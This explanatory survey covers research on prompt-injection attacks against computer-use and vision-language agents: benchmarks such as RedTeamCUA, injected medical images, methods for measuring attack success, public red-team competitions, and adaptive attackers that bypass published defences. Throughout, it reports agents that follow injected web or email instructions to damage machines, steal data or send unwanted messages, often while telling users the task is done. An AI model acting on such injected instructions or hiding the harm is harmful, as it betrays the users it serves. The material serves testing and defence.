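*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) studies attacks that start on a web page and damage the user's computer. Its sandbox connects an Ubuntu virtual machine to private copies of three web services: a forum like Reddit, a chat service and a file-sharing service. Agents can move between the browser and the machine as they would in ordinary use, but nothing they do reaches a real person or website.

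The benchmark combines 9 user tasks with 24 attacker goals. Each pair has four versions, because the user's request can be general or specific and the injection can use ordinary language or code. This makes 864 cases in total. In every user task, the agent finds instructions online and follows them, for example to install software or change a setting. The attacker's goals are to steal data, tamper with it or disrupt the system.

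The attacker can write only where any user of the site could, such as in a forum comment, and doesn't know the exact request given to the agent or anything about the agent's internals. The injections are typed text, but the agents read them in screenshots, so the results concern attacks through visual input.

The main test places each agent directly on the page with the injection, so that poor navigation doesn't hide a weakness. A program then checks the machine for the damage the attacker wanted, and GPT-4o judges from the agent's output whether the agent tried to cause it. Every case runs three times. The first two columns count a case if at least one run qualifies, and the last counts it only if all three runs succeed.

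| Agent | Attempted | Completed at least once | Completed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.0% | 39.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% | 11.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% | 21.6% |
| OpenAI's Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% | 6.0% |
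| OpenAI's Operator, with its checks | 14.1% | 7.6% | 0.1% |

Operator's rate is low in large part because checks pause the agent and ask the user. Liao and colleagues assumed that an attentive user would refuse the harmful step, and the "approves everything" row gives the results without an attentive user.

The data-theft results show why a tester needs to measure both attempted and completed attacks. No agent completed a theft on the forum or the file-sharing service. But GPT-4o attempted 88% of the thefts on the forum and 73% on the file-sharing service, and failed because the thefts took too many steps. A tester who counted only completed attacks would have wrongly concluded that the agents resisted every attack.

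When the researchers added a text description of the screen to the screenshots, the attack completion rate fell for six of the seven agents. For the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell from 31.2% to 16.4%. For Operator with its checks, it rose slightly, from 7.6% to 8.5%. The extra text also made several agents worse at the user's own task.

### Why a more capable agent can do more damage

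The completion rate is the attempt rate multiplied by the share of attempts that the agent manages to finish. Between the computer-use versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attempt rate fell by ten percentage points. But the newer agent finished about 67% of the attacks it attempted, against about 42% for the older one, so completed attacks rose by almost twelve points. (These shares are approximate, since different methods measured attempts and completions.)

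Liao and colleagues saw the same effect in 50 cases where the agent had to find the injected page itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attack in 25 of them. In another 22, it either never reached the injection or tried the attack and failed. Claude Opus 4.5, a later and stronger model, completed the attack in 38 of 46 valid cases (83%) and had only three such failures. The researchers had chosen these cases because they worked best against earlier agents, so the success rates do not describe an average attack.

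A more skilled model does not necessarily complete more attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the injection in 25 of the 50 cases, compared with three for Opus 4.5, and its attack completion rate fell to 50%. It completed every attack it failed to recognise, so a lack of skill no longer protected the user, who was safe only when the model recognised the injection.

The software around a model can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that Skyvern 2.0, the most capable of six open-source set-ups, could perform 85% of their tasks and resisted 58% of the attacks on those tasks. Agent-E could perform only 61% but resisted 80% of the attacks. They excluded tasks that an agent could not perform even without an attack, so Agent-E's higher resistance does not simply reflect its lower success rate on ordinary tasks.

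### From a request to a damaged computer

One of Liao and colleagues' scenarios begins with an ordinary request and ends with harm to the user's machine, although the agent has several chances to stop.

1. **The request.** A user asks the agent to install an unfamiliar program by following advice on a forum. This already gives strangers' text some authority. In the main tests, attacks on the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 47% of cases with general requests and 39% with specific ones. None succeeded when the agent only had to find the instructions and leave the installation to the user.
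2. **The page.** The agent opens a discussion, and the screenshot includes a comment that mixes real installation advice with an instruction to damage the system. The agent could stop here by recognising the attack, as Opus 4.6 did half the time.
3. **The plan.** An agent that does not suspect an attack could still ask whether the extra step serves the user's request. If it does not, the agent can leave it out and continue with the installation.
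4. **The action.** The agent opens a terminal, a window for typing commands. Its software could now pause and ask the user for permission. Operator's checks stopped 33 of the 50 attacks in the tests that started from the user's request, and five succeeded. With a user who approved everything, 21 succeeded.
5. **The result.** The next screenshot may show what the command did. The agent could report the mistake and stop before doing anything worse, although a deleted file may already be gone.

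If the agent misses all these chances, it installs the program and tells the user that the job is done. Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished the user's task in every case where the attack succeeded, so a user who checked only whether the program worked would have had no reason to suspect anything.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Fixed, hand-written attacks succeed much less often against newer commercial models. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried imitations of techniques from earlier papers on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which received both screenshots and a text description of the page. None of 140 attacks on multi-step tasks succeeded, which puts the true success rate for such attacks below about 2.6% with 95% confidence. Saban excluded a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment; with that task included, 2 of 158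 attacks succeeded.

In a smaller, 50-case repeat of VPI-Bench, newer models attempted the attacker's task in only 1 of 30 cases with pop-ups, but in 5 of 20 when the injection was part of the page's content. The same models remained vulnerable to hand-written text outside the browser. Malicious instruction files for coding agents succeeded in up to 100% of cases on Sonnet 4.6 and 79% on GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that the models' resistance is specific to the browser attacks that developers have worked on most.

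Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, compared a fixed attack with an adaptive one on 50 randomly chosen forum cases from RedTeamCUA. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent also completed the user's task. The adaptive attacker was a language model with up to ten attempts per case.

| Agent | Original fixed injection | Adaptive attacker, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 54% |
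| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 28% |

The fixed injection's 16% success rate against Opus 4.6 is far below the 50% that Liao and colleagues reported for the same model, probably in large part because that team selected the most dangerous cases. As in Chen and colleagues' tests, using only the fixed attack would have made the models look much safer, and Gemini would have had a perfect score.

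Wu and colleagues tested commercial computer-use agents built on two smaller models. Injections succeeded in 16.7% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.3% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. These figures may understate how vulnerable the agents are, because some of the injected text was in hidden parts of the page that never appear in a screenshot.

The researchers also ran control cases with no injected text, and agents still sometimes took the unsafe action. The open-source agent SeeAct did so in 50.0% of these cases, compared with 49.4% of the cases with an explicit injection. An agent might, for instance, fill in a credit-card field on a form for choosing courses simply because the field is there. Unless testers also run the task without an injection, they will mistake this kind of carelessness for a successful attack.

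Zhang and colleagues tested pop-ups that look like routine website notices but lead to a harmful page or download. Neither the screen nor the list of page elements showed the destination, so reading page code gave the agent little help. They recorded whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it and completed the harmful action. Without a defence, an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B completed the action in 92.0% of runs when it saw only pixels and 89.3% when it also read page code. An adaptive attacker averaged about 92% in both settings against a range of published defences.

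These rates are weak evidence about the leading commercial models, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. The researchers also set a low threshold for a harmful login, counting any typing on the fake sign-in page. The more lasting problem is that agents have to click on routine notices to use the web, so a model cannot simply learn to ignore them. When the researchers trained a detector on their attack pages, it blocked all the original attacks but also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the pixel-only agent and 76.7% for the other.

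For optimised images, the measured risk depends heavily on what the tester counts as a success. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed optimised patches in the screenshots of open agents and ran 600 cases. The success rate was 84.5% when judged by the model's output, 47.0% when the software also had to turn that output into an action, and 20.3% when the attack had to have a verified effect on the environment.

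Evidence on phones so far covers only the start of this chain. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents on screenshots from ten mobile apps, with injections placed in content that an app's users could have written. All five were vulnerable, but the test used single screenshots and did not measure whether the agents would later correct their mistakes. The more realistic injections were no more successful than the others, so a filter that looks for visually odd content would not reliably catch the dangerous ones.

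## Measuring how often attacks succeed

The success rate for one set of attacks depends heavily on what counts as success, as Liu and colleagues showed in tests with altered screenshots. An attack success rate is a fraction, so a tester can change it without changing the model by choosing a different numerator or denominator. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Their examples are text jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same for injections through images.

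A success rate can be treated as an estimate of a probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates future patients' chance of survival. To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, the distribution of goals an attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack. Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities and both do so accurately.

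### What a tester has to settle first

In the receipt example, a tester would have at least six choices to make before calculating a rate.

| What to settle | The question for the café's receipt |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal | Must the model mention the loyalty card, or sign the user up for it? |
| The attacker's access | Could the café try out its sentence on the same model beforehand? |
| The number of attempts | Does the café get one receipt, or as many as it likes? |
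| The denominator | Does the rate cover all receipts, or only those on which the model could read the sentence? |
| The judge of success | Who decides whether a passing remark about the card counts, and how often is that judge wrong? |
| The error rate without an attack | How often does the model recommend the card when nothing on the receipt asks it to? |

An average over several attack goals can hide large differences in how often attacks succeed and how much harm they do. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a text-based agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet against attacks with five goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely by goal. Running a malicious script was both frequently successful and very damaging.

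An attack's success rate can differ severalfold depending on whether it is measured per scenario or per attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives both rates for a browser test in which an automated attacker wrote ten injections for each of 389 scenarios. The model saw the injections in screenshots or in text taken from the page. It used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting, and had no additional safeguards. At least one injection succeeded in eight scenarios (2.06%), while 0.29% of individual attempts succeeded. Anthropic excluded injections that the model never viewed, because a model that failed to reach the page would otherwise appear resistant.

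Comparisons between attacks are misleading when one gets more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method could draw on 392 responses to each harmful request, and the older method only one. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

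### When the judge is wrong

A judge, whether a person, a program or another language model, can overlook a real success or count a failure as a success. Let α be the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge detects and F the share of failures that it wrongly counts. The measured rate will then be, on average,

Tα + F(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which attacks actually succeed half the time, with a judge that labels about 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured success rates can still differ. If the judge detects 76% of the successes on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, the measured rate is 46%. If it detects 90% of the successes on the second and wrongly counts 30% of the failures, the measured rate is 60%. A tester would conclude that the first system is safer, even though only the judge's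 mistakes differ. Testers should therefore check the judge against human labels separately for each model.

False alarms distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that detects 95% of successes and mistakes 3% of failed attacks for successes will report a rate of about 3.9%. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge mistakes just 1% of failed attacks for successes, and its mistakes are independent, 200 failed attempts per scenario would produce at least one false success in 87% of scenarios.

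In its browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a smaller model as the judge and acknowledged that this judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. For Opus 4.6, a program checked the result instead. A program is more consistent, but it detects only the kinds of damage that its author thought to check for.

### Cancer images and errors without an attack

Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues measured these mistakes before adding any injection in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025). They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy. The user asked the model to describe the image and fill in a template, while the injected instruction told it to name the organ but describe it as healthy.

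The researchers gave the instruction as typed text, as writing in the image, or as writing in an earlier image in the same conversation, so the study's overall rates combine text and image attacks. They also varied the size and contrast of the writing and repeated each test three times. A licensed physician judged whether each answer missed the cancer.

| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection | Reported attack success | Detected cancers lost to the attack |
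|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |

Clusmann and colleagues defined attack success as a model's miss rate with an injected prompt minus its miss rate without one. Reka Core missed 92% of the cancers with the injection and 41% without it, so the 92% alone would overstate the attack's success. The reported figure for Claude 3 Opus is two points below the difference between its rounded miss rates.

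Subtracting the baseline can understate a weak model's vulnerability, because an attack cannot make a model miss a cancer that it would have missed anyway. The last column of the table adjusts for this by dividing the rise in misses by the share of cancers that the model detected without an injection. This assumes that the injection never helped a model find a cancer. By the reported measure, the rise in misses, GPT-4o was much more vulnerable than Reka Core, and Claude 3 Opus was the most resistant. By the adjusted measure, GPT-4o and Reka Core were equally vulnerable, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant. The reported measure describes the extra harm to all patients, while the adjusted measure describes how easily the attack overturns a correct answer.

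Low-contrast writing worked about as well as conspicuous writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the Claude models. Clusmann and colleagues also added a reminder about medical ethics to the prompt, which reduced successful injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly help the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer did not reliably help.

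The abstract gives a total of 594 attacks, but the group sizes in the main results add up to 509. In either case, the attacks are not independent cases, because they all used images from the same 18 patients. The models date from 2024 and several generations have since replaced them, so these rates are not a sound basis for decisions about current models.

### Surgical video and false findings

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 short video clips. The eight tasks included detecting bleeding, finding polyps, spotting a sponge or needle left in the patient and rating the surgeon's skill. In one condition, the researchers added a false statement to the typed question. In four others, they placed a banner with a false finding in the corner of the video for a single frame, the first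 half of the clip or the whole clip. They ran every test three times in February 2026 and reported the share of correct answers.

| Condition | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini-high | Qwen 2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74% | 80% | 65% | 70% |
| False statement in typed text | 26% | 45% | 21% | 21% |
| Banner in first frame only | 61% | 71% | 44% | 39% |
| Banner in last frame only | 57% | 73% | 39% | 59% |
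| Banner in first half | 29% | 54% | 30% | 26% |
| Banner throughout | 22% | 50% | 24% | 16% |

Subtracting these accuracy rates from 100% does not give an attack success rate. o4-mini-high was wrong 35% of the time even without an attack. On a task with several possible answers, a model can also be wrong without giving the answer the attacker wanted. No condition included a harmless banner, which would have shown how much of the accuracy loss came from distraction.

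The banners contained false information rather than instructions. The study therefore provides strong evidence that these models rely on text more than on what the video shows, but weaker evidence about prompt injection.

A follow-up test measured missed bleeds and false alarms separately, using ten clips with bleeding and ten without. A banner falsely stating that there was no bleeding cut Qwen's accuracy on the first group from 100% to 42%. A banner falsely stating that there was bleeding cut its accuracy on the second group from 70% to 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 77% on the first group and from 90% to 67% on the second. Missed bleeds and false alarms have different consequences in an operating theatre, so a test should report them separately. These figures are only rough because each group had ten clips.

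Less conspicuous text also worked on some models. When the researchers disguised the false finding as an equipment reading, o4-mini-high was no more accurate than with the obvious banner, at 50%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. A tester therefore has to keep these settings constant as well, and test the ones the finished product will use.

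### More than one attempt

Both medical studies repeated their tests to average out random variation. An attacker repeats an attack for a different reason, since one success may be enough. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

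1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. The café prints a receipt for every customer, so it could make 200 attempts in a day at almost no cost.

Anthropic measured how the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 in computer use rose with repeated attempts. It used Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that revises its attacks as it goes. With extended thinking and no additional safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt. After 200 attempts, Shade had succeeded at least once for 78.6% of its goals.

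If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's overall success rate would have passed 78.6% after eight attempts, and the chance of failing 200 times in a row would be less than 1 in 10¹⁷. The two published figures therefore cannot come from a single value of p, and some goals must have been much harder than others.

Every success rate after 200 attempts in Anthropic's computer-use tests is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 goals, though Anthropic doesn't give the number. If so, the attacker reached 11 goals and never reached the other three. The table compares two simple assumptions with the published results.

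| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.8% for all 14 goals | 17.8% | 85.9% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 22.7% for 11 goals, zero for 3 | 17.8% | 72.6% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Anthropic's results | 17.8% | – | – | 78.6% |

The second assumption fits both published figures, but so would many others, and the real goals probably varied in difficulty. The attempts were also not fully independent, because Shade adjusted later attempts based on earlier failures. This should have raised the final success rate, so the remaining failures are more surprising, unless Shade kept producing variations of the same weak attack.

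The rates are also quite uncertain. If attacks succeeded on 11 of 14 goals, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 49% to 95%. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, which would be only three fewer goals. Anthropic expects lower rates in ordinary use because the attacker was specially adapted to Claude and the model could always find the injection.

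Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the general pattern. If f(p) describes how common each level of difficulty is, the average chance of at least one success is

1 − ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. For any one scenario, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as k grows. The easy scenarios soon give way, and after that the average depends almost entirely on the hard ones. Putting the average p into the simple formula therefore overstates the result whenever scenarios differ in difficulty and attempts are independent.

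Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this with existing data on mathematics problems and on attempts to jailbreak several models with 159 harmful requests. The data did not include prompt injection, but CAISI's text-based agent behaved similarly. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five goals, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to almost 100% if the goals had been equally difficult.

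Testers cannot use an average single-attempt success rate to estimate the risk from a persistent attacker. They have to record results for each scenario and report the success rate after different numbers of attempts. Even then, a scenario with no successes in 200 attempts may have a small chance of success that would show up after several thousand.

### What zero successes can show

A test with no successful attacks does not establish that the success rate is zero. Suppose that a tester runs n independent trials and every attack fails. If the true success rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

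(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive this bound for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect, and warn against concluding from such a result that a treatment is harmless. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n when n is above about 30.

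The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/129, or about 2.3%. Saban's figure of 2.6% for no successes in 140 trials is higher than 3/140 because it matches the upper limit of a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at that end.

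To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a success. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, an agent would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attacks. Ten versions of an attack on the same web page are not ten independent trials, because whatever protects the model from one version may protect it from the rest.

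A larger problem is that the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Testers cannot draw a random sample of the attacks that people will invent after a model's release, in the way that a drug trial can recruit patients who resemble the drug's future users. Attackers also look for what the test left out. Running 100,000 variations of one familiar attack would give a tiny upper bound but leave unfamiliar attacks untested.

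A measured success rate of zero can be misleading, because a stronger attack may still succeed. In Anthropic's first computer-use test of Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts. A stronger version of the same attack tool succeeded against the same model 28.0% of the time after one attempt and 78.6% of the time after 200. Similarly, in tests of CAISI's text-based agent, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while a new one that CAISI's red team developed for the agent's model succeeded 81% of the time, on user tasks that the team had set aside during development.

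The first question about a prompt-injection test is how skilled the attacker was, how long it spent on the attack and whether it could adapt to the model. Similarly, when a medical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients took part.

### Refusals and unfinished tasks

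A model that refused every request involving an image would have an attack success rate of zero, but it couldn't do useful tasks such as reading receipts. Testers therefore have to record whether the model completed the user's task as well as whether the attacker achieved their goal.

| | Attacker's goal reached | Attacker's goal not reached |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | The user gets the total and an advertisement for the loyalty card | The user gets only the total |
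| User's task not completed | The user gets only the advertisement | The model refuses or fails to read the receipt |

An attack success rate normally combines both boxes in the middle column. Xiong and colleagues counted only the upper one, where the agent does damage but still completes the user's task. This is reasonable for studying attacks that users will not notice, but it leaves out cases where the agent does damage and also fails to complete the task. The right-hand column matters just as much, because a low attack success rate can come from either good answers or refusals.

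Both medical studies show how refusals can drop out of the results. Clusmann and colleagues counted refusals as harmless, which is correct if the only question is whether the model misled a doctor. They excluded Gemini 1.5 because its built-in restrictions prevented it from interpreting radiology images. In the surgical study, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues calculated Qwen's accuracy without the 7% of answers it withheld. Counting those answers as failures would lower its accuracy without an attack from 70% to about 65%, if they were spread evenly.

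A tester can measure how much less useful a defence makes a model with three sets of tasks. Ordinary tasks without an attack show whether the defence has made the model worse at them. The same tasks with an attack show whether the model can ignore the injection and finish the task. Harmless tasks that resemble attacks, such as working through a photographed to-do list, show whether the model now rejects harmless instructions in images too. Wallace and colleagues' text-trained model did worse than their baseline on this third kind of task.

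Even a low false-alarm rate can be disruptive, because most content is harmless. Suppose that one web page in 1,000 contains an injection and that a detector wrongly stops the agent on 2% of clean pages. The user would face about 20 needless interruptions for every real attack.

Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.6 include a trade-off between attack success and false alarms. With an older set of safeguards and without extended thinking, at least one attack succeeded in one of the 389 scenarios (0.26%). With the updated set, at least one succeeded in three (0.77%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but a tester who looked only at attack success would choose the older set. According to Anthropic, the updated safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. It does not give the false-alarm rate alongside that comparison, so a buyer could not calculate how often the agent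 would stop unnecessarily.

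## Finding attacks with human and automated red teams

A success rate depends on the attacks tested, and a red team tries to find attacks that the system's owner does not know about. The team may be security specialists, members of the public competing for prizes, or a language model that writes attacks and learns from the results.

Suppose a company wants to test an agent that reads photographed receipts and files expense claims. The company first sets the scope. The red team may alter the receipts and the emails that carry them, but not the company's own instructions, and it works on a copy of the system with invented employees. The company then chooses goals, such as making the agent approve a false claim or send out someone's bank details. It also sets a budget that limits the team's attempts, time and money.

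The company also has to decide how much of the system the team can see, which may change the result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON, a defence for text-based agents that repeats each run without the user's request and looks for actions that still occur. Their automated attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about MELON and in 95% with a full description of it. They recommend giving human red-teamers the details of every defence, which follows the usual security assumption that an attacker knows how the system works.

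At the end, the team reports each confirmed failure to the company. The report should include the exact input, the system's version and settings, what the agent did, and how often the attack works when repeated. The team also rates severity, which depends on the harm, the access an attacker would need, and whether the user would notice. A receipt that makes the agent leak bank details one time in fifty is more serious than one that always makes it add a friendly remark to the claim.

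The team can also use the attacks for training and testing. It should divide them between the two before training starts, because testing the model on an attack it was trained on doesn't show how it would handle a new one.

### A public competition

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition on indirect prompt injection, with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%).

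In 18 of the competition's 41 scenarios, the agent used text-based tools, such as email or a shop's ordering system. It wrote code in 15 and operated a computer through screenshots in 8. Each scenario began partway through a task, and participants wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or an advertisement. They could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause, information that real attackers rarely have. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any extra safeguards. However, participants could not continue an attack over several turns.

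In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. Because an attack had to meet both conditions, the published rates are lower than the rates at which agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In about half of those, its reply gave no sign of the action, so its published rate is 8.5%.

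That was the highest rate of any model, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. These rates are per attempt. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The other four scenarios were part of a pilot round.) New successes came at a fairly steady pace, so participants would probably have found more in a longer competition.

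Only the competition's eight computer-use scenarios involved images, and three of the 13 models were not tested on them because they could not process images. Attacks succeeded in 3.13% of attempts in these scenarios, compared with 4.82% for text-based tools and 2.51% for coding. The published margin of error implies roughly 38,000 attempts through screenshots. Participants wrote text that appeared on the screen, so the competition did not test adversarial perturbations.

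Some large differences between text and screenshots do not show up in the averages. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time through screenshots and 8.9% through text-based tools, compared with 1.1% and 0.6% for Opus 4.5. Testing a model on injected text therefore cannot safely replace testing it on screenshots.

Afterwards, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones. The British and American government institutes received everything. The public received only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, but on none of the closed models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public contest against agents in the software that companies release.

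### Why a list of old attacks misleads

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 of the successful attacks and replayed them against all the models. Many failed even against the model they had originally broken, so a red team has to repeat an attack before reporting how reliable it is.

The replay also showed that how well an attack transfers depends on which model it had broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5. A stronger model may therefore pass a test built from attacks on weak models even if other attacks would break it.

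Newer models have a similar advantage. In the replay, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison favours the newer model because participants had developed 344 of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro, though some of the improvement may be real.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences for the same problem. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two jailbreaks, and all the tests used text. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The Meta SecAlign paper, for example, had reported 2%, and the Data Sentinel paper had reported that its defence missed almost no attacks.

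For each defence, the researchers chose an attack method that could adapt to it, and they gave the attack plenty of computing power. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded. In rows with figures in both columns, the fixed attack came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for text-based agents, and the adaptive attacker had up to 800 attempts per scenario. Those tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro, except the test of Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

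| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI Detector | Separate detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | 28% | 90% |
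| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request | 0% | 89% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on attacks | 5% | 96% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | – | 100% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test phrase | – | Bypassed in every case |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Optimised prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Training on attacks | – | 100% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The results for GPT-5 Mini with no added defence show most clearly that fixed attacks can understate a model's vulnerability. The fixed attack never succeeded, while the adaptive attacker succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

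These results show that an attacker with ample resources could break the defences, but not that such attacks are common or possible with few resources. In some tests the attacker could also see a detector's confidence score, which would help more than a pass-or-fail result.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 text scenarios from the same benchmark. The fixed attack succeeded in four scenarios. Three adaptive attackers, with 50 to 529 attempts per scenario, succeeded in only five or six. Haiku 5.5 may be much harder to attack, or the attackers may have been too weak. The researchers' own attacker used an open model with 35 billion parameters to write its injections.

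A fixed list is still useful because a developer can run it on every new version with little effort to check whether old weaknesses have returned.

### Automated attackers that learn

Automated red teams differ mainly in how they learn from one attack to the next. Some train the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights so that it does more of what earned a reward. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an attacker, built to test the agent in the Atlas browser.

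The attacker model can test a draft attack in a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would react, and then revise and retest it, often several times, before settling on a final version. It also has access to the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because a serious attack may take many steps, and it may be clear only at the end whether the attack has worked.

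In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI used the attacks its attacker found to train a new version of the agent and to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around it. It released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI published no success rates and did not say whether any attacks used images.

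Other systems leave the attacking model unchanged and keep written notes on what works. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, which builds a library of attack strategies. For each scenario, PIMiner selects up to three relevant strategies and makes up to ten attempts, revising the injection after each failure. After a full set of scenarios, it adds new strategies to the library and records where the old ones failed. The researchers can then use the library against a model that PIMiner has never attacked.

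SIR, the adaptive attacker that Xiong and colleagues used on computer-use agents, also keeps a library, but it learns mainly from failed attacks. After each failure, a second language model identifies what stopped the attack and writes a general principle for getting past it.

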